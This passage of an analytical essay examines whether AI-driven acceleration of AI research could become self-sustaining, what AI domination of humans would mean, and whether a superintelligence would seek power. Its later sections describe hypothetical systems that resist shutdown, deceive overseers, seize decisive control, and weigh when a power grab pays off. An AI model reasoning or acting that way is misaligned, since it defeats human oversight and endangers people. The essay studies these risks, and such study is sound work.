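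Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to indicate where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

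Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk showing other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. The secrecy may be justified, but it means that most of the argument about a loop currently depends on an expert opinion, the 80 per cent figure, whose reasons have not been published.

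METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. That week Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under its policy, this requires overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already passed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

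### How much help a doubling would require

Cotra's main argument is that if AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. She measures AI's ability by effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two factors add up. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

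Cotra also assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1, so multiplying labour by four only doubles research effort. To improve algorithms two to three times as fast, a laboratory's labour must be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the faster pace. Cotra very tentatively estimates that after several months, labour would need to be about ten times as productive.

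Cotra's result is close to the factor of 12 that employees reported, but this agreement is little evidence for either figure. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her starting estimate. If training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and progress is now only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms must be improving 1.6 times as fast and labour must be about 2.6 times as productive. If progress is three times as fast, algorithms must be improving 5 times as fast and labour must be 25 times as productive. METR would not be surprised by either rate of progress.

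Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, under her assumption about labour and experiments, a loop on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if r is above 2, and none of the central estimates for AI software is that high. But Anthropic is still buying chips, which helps progress accelerate even when software alone could not make it do so.

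### A forecast of full automation in 2027

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier calculations with a single model and moved the forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

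METR's figures count against that assumption. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on 10 November that METR's report implies an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. In their previous forecast, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November.

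The forecasters all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers, even if the humans were the best in the world but had to work without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

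| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their gains in productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect that each point on the capability index has on research speed | July or December 2027 |
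| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that the software loop accelerates by itself | some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first, third and fourth methods ignore further acceleration from automation or treat it only crudely, so their dates will be too late if the loop strengthens. The full model includes the effect of automation on later progress, which is one reason its date is earlier. In its typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, where research taste is the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

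The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on the same company's data and one relies on the self-reports that METR considers very weak. Davidson's model assumes that the software loop can sustain itself, so the date it predicts is not evidence that the loop can. The forecasters kept only runs of the full model that it had given a very low probability. Those runs will predict the future well only if the model's structure is right and its settings were wrong. When the forecasters also required that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and reached no strong conclusion about why the model had failed to predict METR's figure.

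The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. That assumption is open to question in late 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

### Shorter tasks and other causes

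After METR's report, Naam renewed his criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how AI performs in ordinary use inside the companies. AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks and the tools sometimes fail. Forecasters who extrapolate from capability scores predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

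Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Rapid exponential growth could close a gap of that size within a year, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

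These figures are consistent with an acceleration of 1.9. Naam's data show how long a task AI can usually complete, whereas METR found that Anthropic's speed-up comes mostly from AI helping people. A researcher who gives AI dozens of 16-minute tasks a day, and can quickly see which failed, may work much faster even if the AI could not do a day's work alone. The data are a more serious problem for the 2027 forecasts, which require AI to work without the researcher. Naam had little information on Anthropic because it publishes less detail than OpenAI, and he considers its secrecy irresponsible.

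Naam also suggests that some of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A laboratory that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier by adopting methods that others have already found. That would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. METR confidently ruled out only one such input, faster growth in training compute. Anthropic could also have spent more on staff, data or experiments, and METR lists causes other than AI among the reasons it may have overestimated the effect.

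Even if METR's guess of 80 per cent is right, a year of doubled progress does not show that the loop sustains itself, since a single large boost to research effort could have the same effect with r below 1. AI's contribution may well have risen quickly during 2026, for example if the AI-attributable acceleration went from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. But employees handing over more of their tasks would produce the same rise, which would end when they had no tasks left to hand over. To tell whether k is at least 1, researchers would have to track the gains due to AI over several generations of models and separate them from the growth in chips, money and staff. METR had one year of accelerated progress to work with, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

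## What domination of humans would mean

Even if researchers showed that k was above 1, they would not know whether the resulting AI systems would dominate people. That depends partly on what "dominate" means. A superintelligence that treats everybody well does not dominate people if domination means enslaving them, but it may if domination means having them at its mercy.

### Power at its holder's discretion

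The word "domination" comes from the Latin *dominus*, a master of slaves. Roman republicans regarded even a slave with a kindly master as unfree, because he could do as he liked only while his master allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit builds a theory of political freedom on this idea in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. He holds that one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can interfere at its own discretion, "with little or no difficulty or danger", even if it never does.

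The agent can be a person or an organised body, such as a company or a state. It can interfere by removing an option, penalising it or misleading someone about it. Suppose an AI system runs a country's payments. It could block a woman's purchase of a train ticket, charge her ten times the fare or tell her that no trains are running. The system could not do these things at its own discretion if a court would reverse them within an hour and replace it. If nobody could do anything about them, the system would dominate her even if it approved every ticket purchase she ever made. There are many degrees between these extremes.

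Isaiah Berlin thought people were free when nobody interfered with their choices, which he compared to open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close the doors at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a colony whose imperial rulers mostly neglect it. If the colony wins independence and its own government passes more laws than the empire did, its people face more interference but less domination.

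Power over others is not always domination. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. If she asks for them tonight, Bob can refuse, but he doesn't dominate her, because she controls the arrangement.

### The narrower sense

Some philosophers think domination requires the use of power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Marilyn Friedman proposed restricting the term to actual or attempted interference. Otherwise a strong man who leaves his weaker neighbours alone would still dominate them, and a devoted nurse would dominate her patients. Another critic imagines that Columbus had sailed along the coast of the Americas without landing. Europeans would still have had the power to destroy the societies there, but it would be odd to call this European domination.

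Defenders of the wider sense answer that laws against assault already check the strong man and the nurse, who could hurt people but would risk punishment. This is a good reply for humans, whose differences in strength are small compared with the power of a state. It is weaker for a superintelligence, because there might be no one powerful enough to punish it.

Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, finds Pettit's idea of domination ambiguous. She thinks that a slave owner dominates because his power comes from a lasting position supported by law and custom, but that a mugger, who has only a momentary chance to interfere, does not. By that standard, an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers for an hour would resemble the mugger. Pettit counts both cases as domination, but he also distinguishes lasting power from a lucky opportunity.

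Writers on AI takeover seem mostly to have the narrower sense in mind. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith among those whose scenarios have AI systems rapidly seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the usual scenario as one in which a misaligned system, perhaps after a period of deception, takes abrupt and harmful action to secure a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The system would dominate people in Pettit's sense as soon as it had this lead, even if it never used it. The difference between having power and using it hardly matters in these scenarios, because the system goes on to use its power, but it matters a great deal if the system is benevolent.

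The definition of domination also affects which premises the argument needs. Showing that a superintelligence would actually subjugate people requires all three premises about conflicting goals, a reason to seek power, and the ability to take it. Domination in Pettit's sense requires much less, because even a system with friendly goals and no interest in power would dominate people if they gave it control they could not take back. This wider claim is therefore easier to establish, but it is also less alarming, and evidence for it is not evidence that machines will subjugate people.

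### Ability, correction and survival

A machine can far exceed humans in ability without having power over them, as chess programs do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system may excel at mathematics, science or programming and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. Its influence also depends on what it can access and what its operators permit. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a superintelligence would have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere because it so far exceeded its overseers. However, Rost is considering a system that already has a role in government, and whether ability alone would be enough to obtain that role is a separate question.

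Domination requires both the power to interfere with people and the absence of a check on that power. A system that nobody can correct meets the second condition but may not meet the first, so losing the ability to correct a system does not by itself amount to domination. When engineers lose radio contact with a space probe, for example, nobody can correct it, but it has no power over anyone. Conversely, a system that its owner can correct at any moment may still give that owner unchecked power over everyone else.

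Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from the permanent disempowerment of people who survive. Humans could be numerous and prosperous but have no say in their future, and they could die out in a war or an accident without machines having ruled them. Evidence that AI might take power from people is therefore not enough to show that it might kill them all, because extinction would require a further mechanism.

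### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI systems become better and cheaper workers, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and production shifts towards what other buyers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that benefit can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to reverse.

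Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. If their spending starts at 70 per cent of the economy and doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, they end up twice as rich but account for only 1.4 per cent of it. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. The process does not require a sudden jump in AI ability or a coordinated attempt to gain power, and making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

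Philosophers disagree about whether this would be domination. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, and in this story each company may just be responding to its competitors. On his view, people would have lost their influence but would not yet be dominated, though particular companies or AI systems might well gain unchecked power over them later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to William Clare Roberts a reading of Marx in which people can be dominated without having a master, because market forces drive anyone who defies them out of business.

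Several AI systems might also dominate people together, even if none could do so alone. The philosopher Frank Lovett calls a group a latent team if its members have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of how to act jointly. Thousands of copies of one model might meet this condition more easily than thousands of strangers would.

Jedlička thinks the gradual scenario is unlikely to unfold as Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it leaves out organised resistance. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change the course of technologies. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, but thought they might not, since pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. The historical record supports Jedlička, but workers who went on strike in the past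 had leverage because their employers needed them. If AI removes that leverage, resistance would have to come early, while people were still needed.

### Four cases

A superintelligence that granted people every wish except its own removal would subjugate hardly anyone under the narrower definition, since it would interfere only with those who tried to remove it. It would dominate everyone under Pettit's definition, because people could live as they pleased only as long as it let them. Rost draws the same conclusion about a perfectly benevolent governor whose citizens have no effective control over it.

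Critics of Pettit reply that freedom from domination is only a more obscure name for security against interference. They would see no loss of freedom under an AI system that was certain to stay kind. Pettit answers that people with a reliably kind master still have a master. He accepts self-restraint as a check only if something within the powerful agent, such as a deep-seated neurosis, makes it unable to interfere. This makes successful alignment hard to classify. A system trained merely to have good intentions would be a kindly master, while training that left it unable to choose to interfere might remove the domination, but people would have difficulty telling the two apart. Rost thinks political philosophy needs new theory here, because Pettit assumed rulers and subjects of roughly comparable intelligence.

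Suppose a superintelligence completely obeys a small group of people, who use it to rule everyone else. Under either definition, the system does not dominate the group, but the group dominates the rest of humanity. People who have lost all say in public life may not care much whether their ruler is a machine. This outcome does not require any of the premises about conflicting goals or power-seeking machines to be true.

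If the group had this power but left everyone alone, it would dominate them only in Pettit's sense. Philosophers who accept this wider sense disagree about what would end the domination. In his earlier work, Lovett held that rules would be enough if everyone knew them and independent judges reliably enforced them, even if the rules favoured the rulers. Pettit requires the people subject to the power to have an equal share in controlling it. A published code of conduct for the group's superintelligence might therefore meet Lovett's earlier standard but not Pettit's.

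A third possibility is that people depend on a system they could in principle switch off. Sienicki and Sienicki do not regard delegation as disempowerment while people can still revise the arrangement, and Rost adds that a formal right to override a system is worth little if nobody can use it in practice. Suppose an AI system manages the food supply of a country with three months of food stored. If engineers could restore the old methods in two weeks, the threat to switch the system off would be credible and work as a check. If restoring them would take two years, the switch would be nearly useless. Under Pettit's definition, the system would then dominate people if it could decide to withhold food. Under the narrower definition, it would do so only if it exploited its position. Dependence alone is not domination under either definition, since people also depend on the power grid, which cannot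 decide to do anything to them.

The last case is a system that exterminates people instead of ruling them. If it could choose whether to kill them and nobody could stop it, it would dominate them in Pettit's sense until they died. Under the narrower definition, killing everyone is interference but need not involve subjugation, since the system might never give orders or require obedience. A prediction that machines would rule humans would then be wrong, although the outcome would be worse than the one predicted. If people died as an unforeseen side effect of the system's actions, the disaster might involve no domination, just as a hurricane does not dominate its victims.

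### The four combinations

One claim entails another only if no coherent story makes the first true and the second false. The hardest story to construct is one in which a runaway occurs but people are not dominated. In existing institutions, overseers can demand explanations, judge results and dismiss officials, and one of these checks may work when another fails. Rost argues that all of them would weaken together under a superintelligence, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the superintelligence does. Rost's suggested remedies include having several such systems check one another and using them only where people can judge the results. In the table's story, people also keep the means to manage without these systems.

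The table uses "domination" in Pettit's sense. The stories show only that each combination is possible. A runaway could still make domination more likely, for example by giving people less time to build effective checks.

| | Domination | No domination |
|---|---|---|
| **Runaway** | A laboratory's AI systems improve themselves to superintelligence within a year. One of them gains control of power, payments and communications. It treats people well, but nobody can remove it. | Self-improvement leads to several superintelligent systems, which design medicines and materials that people can test. The systems check one another, and elected bodies can shut any of them down. Hospitals, farms and power stations can run without them, and regular drills confirm it. |
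| **No runaway** | Each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, and people make most of them over forty years. Governments hand the police, the armed forces and the food supply to AI systems one at a time, until they can no longer take them back. | Self-improvement speeds up research for a few years and then dies out. AI systems remain useful assistants, and the people they affect can challenge their decisions and have them replaced. |

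## Whether a superintelligence would have reason to seek power

People could gradually hand power to AI systems, but the more familiar prediction is that a superintelligence would take it. The philosophical argument for this prediction concerns only the claim about domination and has four premises.

- Intelligence does not determine goals, so a superintelligent system could aim at almost anything.
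- The way people make the system gives it goals that conflict with theirs.
- Power would help the system to reach almost any goal.
- Seeking power over people would serve this system's goals better than anything else it could do.

Many versions of the argument leave out the last premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices reliably bring closer, whether or not the system feels anything. The system pursues a final goal as an end in itself and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

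### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the "orthogonality thesis". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, on which a system could in principle sit at any point. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom reasons that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. A route planner, for instance, finds the fastest way to a bank whether the user is a customer or a robber.

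He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He argues this both for physically possible agents and for AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that no real computer could run.

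The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend this claim about possibility and then go on as if they had shown that hostile goals were likely. The criticism is fair, because showing that a superintelligence could have hostile goals does not establish how likely it is to have them.

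### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the usual conclusion. The standard argument, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, so superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction. They think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, which is more of what people have, including the ability to reflect on goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal that somebody else has set.

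Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, the program realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. They argue that a program that considers only the board is harmless, and that to become dangerous it must consider its wider situation. A general does this when deciding that a battle is not worth fighting, while a foot soldier just carries out orders. They ask why a system capable of such reasoning would never wonder whether winning was worthwhile.

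In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and would sometimes do so, but he expects it to change them only in unusual situations. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. If a system that maximises paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, so it will nearly always keep the one it has.

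Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the Moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. For a program that defines "negative utility" as winning fewer games of Go, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is also false. The program could fully understand what people mean when they call killing wrong and still have no reason of its own to avoid it.

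This reply largely answers the charge of ambiguity. A system could have every human ability to reason about ethics and still be unmoved by its conclusions. But the reply assumes that the system has one stable final goal against which it measures everything. Reflection can change people because they are often unsure what they ultimately want. An AI system with similarly confused aims might also change as it reflected, for better or worse. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

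### Whether it would discover what is right

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover moral facts as it discovers facts about physics, and give up a goal such as making paperclips. Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are more strongly motivated to do it. David Hume denied that beliefs can move anyone to act without some desire.

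Häggström points out that the realist's hope depends on three claims. They are that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent that knows it will feel compelled to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. If each claim had a 60 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three being true would be about 22 per cent.

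Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might be superb at planning but lack some faculty that full moral understanding requires. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those on future Tuesdays. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still plan his painful Tuesdays with great skill. Bostrom's argument works because he counts only this kind of skill as intelligence. It doesn't settle whether the systems people build would have the missing faculty.

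A superintelligence that obeyed the true morality could also be dangerous. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered the possibility that, if only pleasure and suffering count morally, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so everyone would die. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, and he concludes that it makes a catastrophe less probable but not impossible.

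### Goals that nobody chose

If intelligence does not determine a system's goals, those goals depend heavily on how people build the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them in detail. Developers do not write goals into a model's weights, and no one can reliably identify its goals by inspecting the weights.

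Suppose a laboratory rewards a model whenever users rate its answers highly. The model could end up aiming to help users, to get high ratings, or to produce the kind of text that used to get high ratings. As long as these aims lead to the same answers during training, they earn the same score, so the training program cannot favor the one the laboratory intended. They lead to different behavior only later, for example when the model can alter the ratings.

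Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured only genes that led to more surviving offspring, yet it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, which led to survival and children in the conditions of the time, rather than people who care above all about spreading their genes. Once people understood enough chemistry, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find similarly unforeseen ways of getting whatever it has come to want. They think healthy, free humans would almost certainly not be the most efficient way to satisfy those wants.

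Other researchers expect training to work much better than this. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope observe that evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through genes, whereas developers can adjust every connection in an artificial network and choose all its training data. They also think that human values are fairly simple and appear throughout the text on which language models train, so a model should learn them early, well before it is capable enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system can know exactly what people value without valuing it itself.

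The comparison with evolution shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce a desire for another. It is much weaker evidence of how large the mismatch will be, because natural selection never tested organisms in hypothetical future conditions or corrected them when they failed, as developers can with AI. A mismatch also need not be disastrous. People live safely among strangers with different values, partly because no stranger has enough power to ignore everyone else. Whether a superintelligence with a slightly mistaken goal would seek that much power depends on how useful power would be to it.

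### Why power is useful

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot, unless its makers take special precautions, will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so staying on is a means to its goal.

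Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word misleadingly suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not doing so would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want.

Omohundro also expected advanced systems to become increasingly like the ideal agents of economics, which give every outcome a value and choose the action with the highest expected value. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A system that can modify itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that seldom meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies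 may lose little by keeping them, and avoids the effort of removing them.

Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such means and, less famously, conditions under which they would not be worth pursuing.

| Means | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
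|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its goal. | An exact copy could do the work instead. |
| Keeping the same final goal | The agent's future self will still pursue it. | Others will cooperate only if the agent adopts a new goal. |
| Better thinking | Decisions improve. | Good advice is available, or thinking costs more than it brings in. |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more. | Developing it costs too much or creates new dangers for the agent. |
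| More resources | The agent can build, calculate and defend more. | It lacks the technology to use them, or competitors have already taken them. |

Better thinking is not always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Häggström describes a case in which an AI has reason to change its final goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then get the most paperclips by adopting the new goal.

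### The objection that dominance is an evolved trait

Many scientists consider it naive to predict that machines will seek power. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) objected that such predictions project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that despots are the product of natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate".

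In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argue that people easily confuse intelligence with the wish to compete because intelligence helped our ancestors compete for status. Among Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent, females cooperate closely without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males fight for access to females. The people who seek power are also rarely the cleverest. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have not developed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

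This last claim is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Both sides agree that intelligence does not come with goals, but they disagree about what follows. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun and Zador, in an exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, by imagining a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee and a person who might switch it off before it does so. If the robot has a button that disables the person, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing it. According to Parlons Futur, a French newsletter that also reprinted the debate, Russell stressed that this requires "no hatred, no desire for power" and no built-in survival instinct.

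Russell's reply shows that the objection fails as a general refutation, because a machine could seek power as a means to its goals without any wish to dominate. Pinker, Zador and LeCun still remove one common reason for expecting conflict. Human despots often pursue power far beyond any use they have for it, but a machine without their instincts would pursue it only where it served some other goal. It is less clear that AI systems will lack those instincts, since language models learn from human writing and may pick up human motives along with human knowledge.

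Competition could also produce similar traits. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes the view of Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, that rivalry between companies and armed forces already subjects AI systems to a kind of natural selection, which will make them selfish and eager for dominance. But selection favours whatever helps a system to spread, and companies mostly want to buy obedient systems, so it may favour obedience, just as breeders made cattle more docile than their wild ancestors. Hendrycks's prediction is more plausible where systems can spread without people choosing them.

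### From useful to worth seeking

A system can have a reason to seek power without having sufficient reason to do it. Similarly, more money would be useful to nearly everyone, and robbing a bank is one way to get it, yet few people rob banks. Explanations for the public usually leave out this distinction. A Reuters explainer that TimesLIVE published in September 2026, for example, describes the paperclip story as suggesting that almost any goal pushes a sufficiently capable system to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

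Several things must be true before a system for which power is useful would actually seek power over people. It has to choose its actions by their effects on the world over a long enough period for power to pay off. It must be unable to get what it needs more cheaply by asking, trading or waiting. Nothing else that it cares about, such as honesty or obedience, may outweigh the gain. The attempt must also be worth the risk of failure, which can be written as an inequality:

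p × (value if it gains power) + (1 − p) × (value if it fails) > value of the best alternative

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the system's own goals determine all the values. Bostrom's boldest predictions are about a superintelligence without serious rivals, for which p is high and further resources keep getting easier to acquire. He says that acquiring more resources may often not be worthwhile for weaker agents, and that nobody fully understands how other superintelligences would change the calculation.

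*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* criticises both sides of the exchange about the coffee robot for missing the more informative question of how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a system learns to seek it. Russell showed that in some situations the best plan involves disabling a person, but someone could just as easily describe situations in which it does not.

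### A machine that proves theorems

Suppose some mathematicians ask a superintelligent system to prove a theorem. It could do this on their computers, or it could first try to seize most of the world's computers, in which case people might stop it and switch it off. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose first that training rewarded the system for every proof and left it with the unbounded goal of proving as many theorems as possible. If it cooperates, it will prove 1,000 theorems before the mathematicians replace it. If it tries to take control of the world's computers, it will prove a million if it succeeds and none if it fails. The attempt is therefore worth making whenever the chance of success is greater than one in a thousand. People matter to the system only because they own the computers and can switch it off, so it would seek power over them only as a means of proving more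 theorems.

Suppose a superintelligence has a bounded goal, where a proof of one particular theorem is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything. It has a 90 per cent chance of finding a proof on the mathematicians' computers and a 99 per cent chance on the world's. If p is the chance that it succeeds in seizing the world's computers, trying makes sense only if p × 0.99 is greater than 0.90, which requires p to be above about 91 per cent. If it could raise its chance of finding a proof to 97 per cent by asking for a few more computers, p would have to be above about 98 per cent. The bounded goal makes the gamble far less attractive, but a superintelligence might be confident enough to take it.

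A theorem prover might have reason to keep acquiring resources even after finding a proof. Bostrom describes a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them, check that they met the specification, and then check its checks, acquiring more resources for every test. Each test is worth less than the last, but the system has no reason to stop as long as nothing else is worth more. Similarly, a theorem prover that was 99.99 per cent sure of its proof could still gain up to 0.0001 by checking further. A penalty of 0.001 for each additional computer would outweigh that gain, so the prover would have no reason to acquire even one. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the extreme case of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would limit its own growth.

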